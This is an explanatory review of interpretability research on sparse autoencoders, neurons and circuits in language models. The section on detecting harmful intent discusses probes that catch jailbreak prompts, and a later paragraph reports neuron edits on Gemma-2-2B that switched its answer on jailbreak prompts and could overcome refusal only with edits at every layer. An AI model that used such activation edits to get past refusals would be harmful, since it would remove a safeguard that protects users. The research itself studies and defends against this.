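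Specifying new directions for each token takes many bits, but quadrupling the size of a dictionary of directions adds only about 2 bits per active latent. The larger dictionary also takes four times as much space, but it only has to be stored once.

### One direction with most of the variance

In many language models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few dimensions. Early layers produce these massive activations, which cause other tokens to attend to the tokens that have them. In GPT-2, they affect only about 1.4% of tokens, but they are so large that one direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle layer. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, PC1 accounts for 99.9%.

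Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this distorts explained variance. A single coefficient, the position along PC1, is enough to explain 97% of the variance in GPT-2. SAEs also reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w₁) × unexplained share outside PC1,

where w₁ is the share of the variance that lies along PC1. An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

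For this reason, Delisle and Tan exclude PC1 when they compare methods. The model needs PC1, but its size can be mostly independent of the text, and every method captures it accurately. Many published scores don't have this problem, because some SAEs rescale each token before encoding. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share outside PC1 was 10.9 times the overall unexplained share in the original activations, but only 1.03 times after rescaling.

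### Principal components against an SAE

Delisle and Tan tested two versions of PCA, each using PC1 plus 64 other coefficients per token. One used the next 64 components for every token, and the other used the 64 with the largest values on each token. The SAEs had four times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The table shows the share of variance outside PC1 that each method left unexplained.

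| Model | PCA, fixed | PCA, chosen per token | SAE | SAE trained without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because an ordinary SAE has to use some of its 64 active latents to represent PC1, while PC1 doesn't count toward PCA's limit here. On Qwen's massive-activation tokens, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active latents had directions partly aligned with PC1. All these scores come from the SAEs' training activations, but the ordinary SAEs did about as well on new text (0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.26 for Llama).

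The SAE's lead comes partly from its larger dictionary. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the unexplained share was 0.13 with 6,144 latents, 0.15 with 3,072 and 0.18 with 1,536. If the trend continues, an SAE with 768 latents, as many as there are principal components, would leave a little over 0.2 unexplained. On that estimate, dictionary size accounts for perhaps a third of the gap between the SAE and the per-token version of PCA.

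The SAE still leaves less unexplained than fixed components when the bits needed to name its latents are counted. With k cut to 32 and 3,072 latents, the SAE left 0.18 unexplained. Naming 32 of 3,072 latents takes 253 bits, so the whole code takes 509 bits at 8 bits per value. At the same precision, 64 fixed components take 512 bits and left 0.54 unexplained. Fixed components could use those bits better, though. At 3 bits per value, 170 components would fit in 512 bits, so a strict comparison would have to find the best precision for each method.

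The improvement from fixed to per-token PCA is not evidence of sparsity, because keeping the largest values on each token also helps with pure noise (for 64 of 768 values, it raises the explained variance from 8% to 39%). The SAE's further improvement is more impressive, but PCA is a fairly weak baseline because it chooses directions for their variance, not for how few of them a token needs. A stronger baseline would be 768 orthogonal directions trained for sparsity, and Gaussian noise with the activations' covariance would again be a useful control. For now, the results are strong evidence against describing these activations with a small fixed set of directions, and weaker evidence for the SAE's particular latents.

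### Latents as inputs to a probe

A linear probe uses labelled examples to learn a weight for each dimension of the activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents make better inputs to a probe than the activation itself. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or an athlete plays basketball, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. For each task, their SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

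Someone building a probe can try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this with five methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression, and then added SAE probes to the set. An SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

These tasks had plenty of clean data, which leaves little room for SAE probes to benefit from starting with meaningful units. The researchers therefore degraded the data by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping labels at random. SAE probes still gave no meaningful improvement on average.

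They also did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5). When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase.

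A weak baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the dense probe was also given a way to combine tokens.

Probes performed better when trained on SAEs with a higher L0 and when they used more latents. This fits the evidence that many SAEs have too low an L0, but a code with more active latents would preserve more information even if the network had no sparse features.

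In one case, a single SAE latent was clearly better than a dense probe. The data was a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. A latent that detects ungrammatical text matched the corrected labels better than a dense probe trained on the original ones. This is a plausible strength of SAEs, since they learn their latents without labels and so can't learn labelling errors.

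### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task closer to what overseers need, detecting harmful requests from users. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmless prompts looked dangerous, for example because they asked for the number of words in a harmful request. The test set used prompt sources and jailbreaks that were absent from training. The researchers expected an SAE probe to do better here because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

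The dense probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents were much worse and couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents together fit the training data and did well on new prompts of a familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Compared with probes on the original activations, these lost about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. A probe on the reconstruction can use every dimension, so the restriction to a few latents can't explain this loss. The reconstruction lacked some of the information that helps a probe generalise.

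The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the dense probe also benefited from data cleaned with the help of latents. By inspecting latents, the researchers had found that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this difference and other giveaways before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws in their own data, then showed that they could have found them by checking which ordinary text most activates a dense probe.

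This result and other negative ones led Smith and colleagues' team to give SAE research a lower priority, though they are more cautious about the cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary, or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The latents may also represent accidental patterns as well as they represent meaningful ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to select the meaningful ones.

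### Reading a concept and writing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks for the same 500 concepts per layer, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The first task was to detect a concept in a text. The second was steering, which means changing the activations so that the model works the concept into its answer. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

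| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.62 |

The difference in means is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights.

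The concepts came from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, yet the described latents detected them poorly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Poor descriptions, rather than missing latents, therefore caused most of the SAEs' deficit in detection. But simple word counts reached an AUC of 0.91, so this test provides little evidence about whether any of the methods represent more than vocabulary.

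The linear probe detected concepts better than the SAE latents but was worse at steering the model. A probe can use any direction that separates the examples, including directions with little influence on the model's output. A direction's accuracy at detecting a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction, whether it comes from a probe or an SAE.

Later work improved the SAE's steering score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each site and layer, they kept the 50 best latent-tag matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each match. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting.

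Some latents steer well, but the selection favoured them. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the concepts were simpler. Sparsity hardly seemed to matter, since SAEs with an L0 of about 10 steered about as well as denser SAEs for the same layers. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and see it mainly as a way to check labels.

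### Which readouts survive compression?

A reconstruction can be accurate and still omit the information a probe uses. If a property lies along a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance, an SAE that drops this direction loses 0.1 percentage points of explained variance, but the accuracy of a probe for the property may fall to chance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post that accompanied Kantamneni and colleagues' study, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

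Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same L0 but preserve different readouts (quantities that a linear function can predict from the activation). In a simplified version of the problem without sparsity, leaving out a direction costs σ² in squared error, where σ² is the total variation along it over n examples. The cost to readouts is

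(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²,

where λ is the penalty on the probe's weights. With nλ = 0.1, directions with σ² of 100 and 1 cost 100 and 1 in squared error, but 0.998 and 0.83 in readouts. Squared error makes the weaker direction look almost worthless, although a probe can read it nearly as well as the stronger one.

Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalises differences between the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations and those of probes fitted to the reconstruction. Over three pairs of training runs, this reduced readout distortion by 10.6–11.4%, with no increase in reconstruction error and about the same L0. Some of the signal that Smith and colleagues' SAEs lost might therefore be recoverable without making the code denser.

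Preserving readouts didn't make the latents themselves more useful. On a small Pythia model, probes limited to five latents did very slightly worse with the new SAE than with an ordinary one. On GPT-2, the new reconstructions also lowered the model's accuracy by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on a task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Probes are fitted to the changed reconstructions, so they can adapt to them in a way the rest of the model can't.

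### Sparse features, dense probe

A dense probe can outperform a sparse one even if every feature in the network is sparse. Suppose there are 200 equally common kinds of harmful request, each with its own feature, and every harmful prompt has exactly one of them. A probe limited to 20 latents detects 10% of harmful prompts and can't distinguish the rest from harmless ones, which gives an AUC of 0.55. A dense probe can add the 200 directions together and reach an AUC of 1. Smith and colleagues' probes needed far fewer latents to fit the training data, so their case is less extreme, but unfamiliar prompts could well involve features that the training data lacked.

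The dense probe also has labels from the start, while an SAE has to learn a dictionary for everything in the text without knowing the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a reconstruction gives a classifier less information than the original activation does. They argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought to label, such as what makes people click on a headline. This reasonably explains the mixed record so far, and it means that most of the comparisons that SAEs lost are poor tests of whether features are sparse.

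Dense probes can also fail because features are sparse and in superposition. For example, three features can share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle and at most two features present at once. A probe for feature 1 trained only on examples with features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 can separate the two groups perfectly with a straight line along the direction of feature 2. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, the probe misses feature 1 whenever feature 3 is stronger. Searching for the shortest non-negative code gets every case right, because each point lies between only one pair of directions.

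*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports this kind of failure on new combinations of known concepts. SAEs also failed, even with full supervision, but a method that solved for each input's sparse code separately recovered the features. An SAE can therefore do worse than a probe because its encoder is poor, even when a better sparse method would outperform both. The near-perfect dense probe for harmful intent shows that some changes in the data don't cause this problem.

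### A good sparse fit without sparse parts

Good reconstruction can also be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed in artificial tests that an SAE can fit data fairly well while missing most of the true features. Similarly, in real models, a sparse code reproduces PC1 accurately from pieces that aren't part of the network.

Suppose the signal is a·v, where v is the direction of PC1. An SAE could represent it with one latent along v. It could also use two latents along

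cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. If each has strength a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strong they are, so it has no reason to prefer the single latent as long as there are places to spare. A different training run can choose a different u.

Delisle and Tan found such groups of latents, which they call tiles, in all ten models they studied, usually making up about 1% of the dictionary. They then ranked latents by how much worse the model became at predicting text when they set each one to zero, a common way to find important latents. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

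Tiles rank so high because removing one breaks the cancellation. With θ = 60°, removing one of the two latents leaves half of the signal along v and adds a component along u that the model never produced and that is 87% as large as the original signal. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1 caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. So an ablation can make a latent look essential even though it corresponds to nothing in the network.

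A penalty on the strength of the latents favours the single latent, because the pair needs a total strength of a/cos θ and the single latent needs only a. Adding this penalty to the TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that matched in another run from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. This supports the earlier guess about why SAEs with the original penalty agree more between runs. Over the whole dictionary, agreement rose only from 46% to 57%, so tiles explain the instability of the top-ranked latents much better than instability in general.

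Leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking also helps. Delisle and Tan tested this by editing latents to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are", as if the subject of the sentence had changed between singular and plural. An edit counted as a success only if a matching edit for a different noun left the verb unchanged. On Pythia-1.4B, edits to five latents from the original top 50 never succeeded, and neither did edits to random latents. Edits to five latents from the top 50 after this correction succeeded 32% of the time. The rate was 9% on GPT-2, 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B and 65% on Gemma-2-2B, where it was just as high without the correction. At least some sparse latents therefore have a specific effect on the model's output, though intervening on latents from a different dictionary might work equally well.

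## Are a network's own neurons and circuits sparse without a learned dictionary?

A network's neurons are part of the network itself, so researchers can study them without choosing or training a dictionary. If a few neurons account for most of the network's behavior, a dictionary's training objective can't be the reason. The result can still depend on where researchers measure, how they pick the important neurons, and what they do to the others.

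Most of a language model's neurons are in its MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between tokens. An MLP block multiplies the incoming activation by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection. The neurons are the numbers just before the down-projection. If neuron j has the value hⱼ, the block's output is

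h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_N w_N,

where wⱼ is a fixed vector that belongs to neuron j. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. The output of each block has only 4,096 numbers.

### Active neurons and neurons that matter

A layer's activity is sparse if few neurons have large values on a given token, and its causal effect is sparse if few neurons influence the prediction. Neither guarantees the other, because a strongly active neuron may have little effect on later layers, and a weakly active neuron may change the prediction when two words are almost equally likely.

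Active neurons are easy to count in OPT, an older family of models whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the rest detected single tokens or short phrases. Most newer models use smoother activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so the count depends on the threshold for calling a neuron active.

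Another approach is to set the weakest neurons to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model form groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

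Some of this would happen in any set of coordinates, since the largest 7.8% of values hold about 38% of the variance even in Gaussian noise. A good control would rotate the neurons' values at random before removing the weakest ones. If W is the down-projection and R a rotation, then

Wh = (WRᵀ)(Rh),

so the rotated values produce exactly the same output until someone starts deleting them. If deleting 92% of the rotated values did far more damage, the neurons would be better units than arbitrary directions.

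The 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active for every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included it and found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% at the same loss.

The same study tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The other three families of dense models, which have no router, showed the same pattern.

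| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. The number determines how much someone would have to read to cover everything a model uses on one token, and 286,000 neurons is far too many for a person.

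### Two hundred neurons for a verb

A single decision may need far fewer neurons than a whole prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to choose between a singular and a plural verb. It uses an existing benchmark with four kinds of sentence. The simplest kind pairs "The parents are" with "The parent is", and the other three add a phrase or clause after the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

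The score m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, measured on the raw scores that it later turns into probabilities. To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to that neuron's average value and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. They then set the neurons in the circuit to their averages, left the others alone, and computed

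completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 6, the model with every neuron set to its average value scores 1, the circuit alone scores 5.5, and the model without the circuit scores 1.5. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Completeness is needed because a network might contain two copies of the same mechanism. Either copy alone would be faithful, but removing one would leave the other working, so completeness would stay high.

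Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the output of the MLP block, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues used the neurons before the down-projection and found circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that each neuron adds a vector with thousands of non-zero entries to the output, so its effect is spread across thousands of output coordinates. The smaller circuits didn't come from having fewer units to choose from, because each block has more neurons than output coordinates.

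The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents, and the remaining gap came from the method for picking neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in small steps from its value on "The parent" to its value on "The parents". At each step it measures how a small change in the neuron's value affects m, then it averages these effects and multiplies by the total change. These estimates are noisy in deep networks, so Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. RelP computes the neuron's effect on m using a simplified copy of the model, in which the normalisation, the attention pattern and part of each neuron's non-linear function stay fixed at their values for that sentence.

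With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were roughly the same size as the best SAE circuits. The comparison somewhat favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit.

RelP can't have created this sparsity, because it only produces a list of neurons, which the researchers then tested on the original model with sentences they hadn't used to make the list. If the decision needed 20,000 neurons, no method could find 200 that pass this test. A poor method can, however, miss a small circuit and make the network look dense, so the earlier impression that neuron circuits are dense was partly a product of where and how people measured.

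The connections are less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The count of 200 neurons excludes the attention layers, which carry information about the subject to the position of the verb.

Agreement is also an easy case because the score compares only two verbs and ignores the rest of the prediction. This explains how 200 neurons can be enough here when inneratom-ai found that an OLMo model of similar size needs about 105,000 per token to preserve its predictions for all possible next tokens on ordinary text.

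### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested questions that take more than one step, using 50 examples such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had traced this task in another model using a learned dictionary, and Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis using the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

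For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling the "state" group did not change the model's top answer, but scaling each of the other five changed it in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named state capitals, but not Austin.

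The circuit looks tidier than it is because only 23 of the 257 neurons (9%) were chosen, and their groups match the categories that the earlier study had found. Some labels are also imprecise. The main description of one "Dallas" neuron is Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The interventions are stronger evidence than the labels. Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions in the whole set.

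Refusal of harmful requests seems harder to control with a few neurons. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project, tested jailbreak prompts on Gemma-2-2B. For some prompts, changing 100–200 neurons was enough to switch the first word of the answer, and had more than 200 times the effect of changing random neurons. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the same method had about half the effect and did not overcome the refusal. Overcoming it required changes to every layer at every position in the prompt.

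### Does each neuron have one job?

A small circuit is easier to understand if its neurons mean the same thing everywhere. In 2023, there seemed to be strong evidence that they don't. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. The same year, an OpenAI project used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most lenient measure.

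Cammarata, who helped start that project, now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, as do Tigges and colleagues.

In most recent models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, a gate that is near zero when the neuron is off and a second number that can be positive or negative. The neuron can therefore add its vector w or subtract it, with opposite effects on the output. Cammarata counts adding and subtracting as two separate "poles", just as an SAE represents such a quantity with a pair of opposite latents. Splitting neurons this way is reasonable, but it doubles the number of units, and a pole will usually look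 simpler than the neuron it came from.

The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and it depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata judged about 97% of neurons not to be arbitrary mixtures, but that figure includes neurons with several related functions. The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself" as training progressed. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed step by step in this way, and superposition is the wrong explanation for them.

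This history makes the mixture less arbitrary, but someone who sees the neuron fire still doesn't know whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself". With enough intermediate steps, one could connect almost any two inputs, so a definition of "one job" needs to limit the number of steps.

Cammarata has better evidence from InceptionV1, an older image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same. If the network had mixed concepts because it was short of neurons, a change that added no neurons should not have helped this much. Smaller versions of the improved model were also easy to interpret, with neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general instead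 of several for particular kinds. It is less certain that the same reasoning applies to language models, since they have to handle a much wider range of things.

Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest another reason why neurons looked less interpretable than they are. Most earlier work described a neuron by the text that activates it, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what it adds to the output. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds the name "John" to the output, but an automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

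To read what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

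These results contradict the older ones less directly than they appear to. A neuron can respond to academic citations, web requests and Korean text and still add only one concept each time. Its effect on the answer is then easier to predict, but its activation still doesn't reliably indicate a citation. The J-lens may also miss computations that don't correspond to words, such as adjusting the confidence of a prediction.

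Neurons can be readable even when the mechanism they belong to isn't sparse. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. A language model given a neuron's description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced it with activity simulated from its description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for strong activations. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

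Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split individual neurons further. They compare a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary and search for rotations that make a few words match much more strongly than the rest. The resulting "vocabulary channels" are sparse and interpretable, which suggests that a single neuron can hold several meaningful parts. But the search maximises the kurtosis of these matches, so sparse channels are to be expected, just as low L0 is in an SAE. Whether the network uses the channels separately still needs to be tested.

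### Neurons that back one another up

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks before looking for circuits. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, looked for groups of neurons without choosing tasks first. They ran 10 million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B, listed the five most influential neurons in each layer for each prediction, and looked for neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies. They then tested these groups, or communities, on new text.

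One community consists of six neurons in six different layers and makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". When the text is "Diagnostic services play an", removing these neurons changes the model's top next word from "essential" to "crucial". Over thousands of texts ending in "an", removing them changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, from a starting point of 0.57. When the researchers instead kept the six and removed nearly all the other 86,000 neurons in those layers, the probability changed by only 0.08. They also kept four neurons that are important for a large share of all text. These "always on" neurons resemble the dense latents that SAEs learn.

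The six neurons can largely replace one another. Shilov and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions don't change. With the other neurons in those layers removed, the divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, 0.68 with only the strongest, and 4.56 with none. Yet removing any one neuron from the full six, even the strongest, barely mattered. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six has anything to do with "an". By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

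Across all the new text, communities of up to 128 neurons explained at least part of the prediction in 10.3% of cases. A community counted if, in at least one layer, removing it changed the prediction substantially and removing nearly everything else did not. The figure falls to 3.3% if the same community has to meet this test in at least twelve layers. In a smaller run, real communities explained 9.9% of cases and communities with shuffled members explained 2.9%, so chance groupings account for some of the total but not most.

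The true share could be higher than 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each text, so they would miss any mechanism spread over several positions, and their method finds common behaviours more easily than rare ones. Still, the cases it explains are mostly simple. An automatic classification put half of them under common phrases or the suppression of particular words, and only 2.9% under retrieving information or computing something. The result is good evidence that some behaviours have sparse causes in the neurons themselves, but it doesn't show whether the other 90% of predictions do.

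### Does the same circuit come back?

A circuit that accounts for a behaviour on average may not be the one the model uses each time. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task and measured consistency and specificity. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples, and specific if removing it hurts its own task more than other tasks.

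They did this for large parts (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual neurons. The table shows the results when each example's circuit contained the top 10% of parts, picked with a form of integrated gradients. A part counts as recurring if it appears in the circuits of at least half the examples.

| | Large parts | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a circuit made up of recurring parts (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
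| Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The large parts recur because nearly every task needs them, so they reveal little about any one task. The neurons are specific to their task, but few of them recur. This seems to conflict with the result from Arora and colleagues, whose 200 neurons also worked on sentences that were not used to select them.

The size of the circuits may explain much of the conflict. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% is at least 22,900 neurons for every example. If only a few hundred matter for a task, most of each circuit is irrelevant to it, and there is no reason to expect the same irrelevant neurons to recur across examples. The median of 3.9% of each circuit is still roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons per example, and removing the recurring neurons substantially hurt performance on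 most tasks. Li and Subramani found low reuse at every size they tried, but their smallest circuits, at 1%, still had more than ten times as many neurons as Arora and colleagues needed. Repeating the test with the top 200 neurons would show how much of the inconsistency is due to circuit size.

The choice of attribution method affects which neurons are in a circuit more than it affects the circuit's size. For the same task, integrated gradients and RelP gave neuron circuits with an overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Several different sets of neurons may each be able to perform the task, as with the neurons for "an". There is therefore better evidence that a small circuit exists than there is for which neurons belong to it. Similarly, two SAEs can both reconstruct activations well with different latents.

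In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. In this test, the learned dictionary mostly didn't group the varying neurons into stable units.

The damage caused by disabling a circuit is also, by itself, little evidence of what the circuit is for. Researchers have ruined the predictions of a 72-billion-parameter model by disabling just three neurons. The model would no longer be able to add, but that wouldn't make those three neurons a circuit for addition.

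### Training a network to be sparse

Researchers can impose sparsity during training rather than look for it in an ordinary network. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But at a given size, the sparser models were less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

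The loss in capability suggests that ordinary networks benefit from their many connections, which fits the 100 or so connections per neuron in Arora and colleagues' circuits. It doesn't show that they need them all, because sparse networks may just be harder to train, in which case a better training method would recover some of the lost capability. The experiment also concerns weights, not activations. A neuron with thousands of connections can still be inactive on nearly every token, as many in OPT are.

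A small drop in performance from forcing sparsity would be just as hard to interpret, because it would show that a capable sparse network exists, not that ordinary training finds one. Requiring sparse activity can also move information instead of removing it. Anthropic researchers gave a model an activation function that favours the largest values in a layer and suppresses the rest. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the model performed worse. An extra normalisation step restored its performance, and the researchers later suspected that it did this partly by letting the model store overlapping features in the small values.

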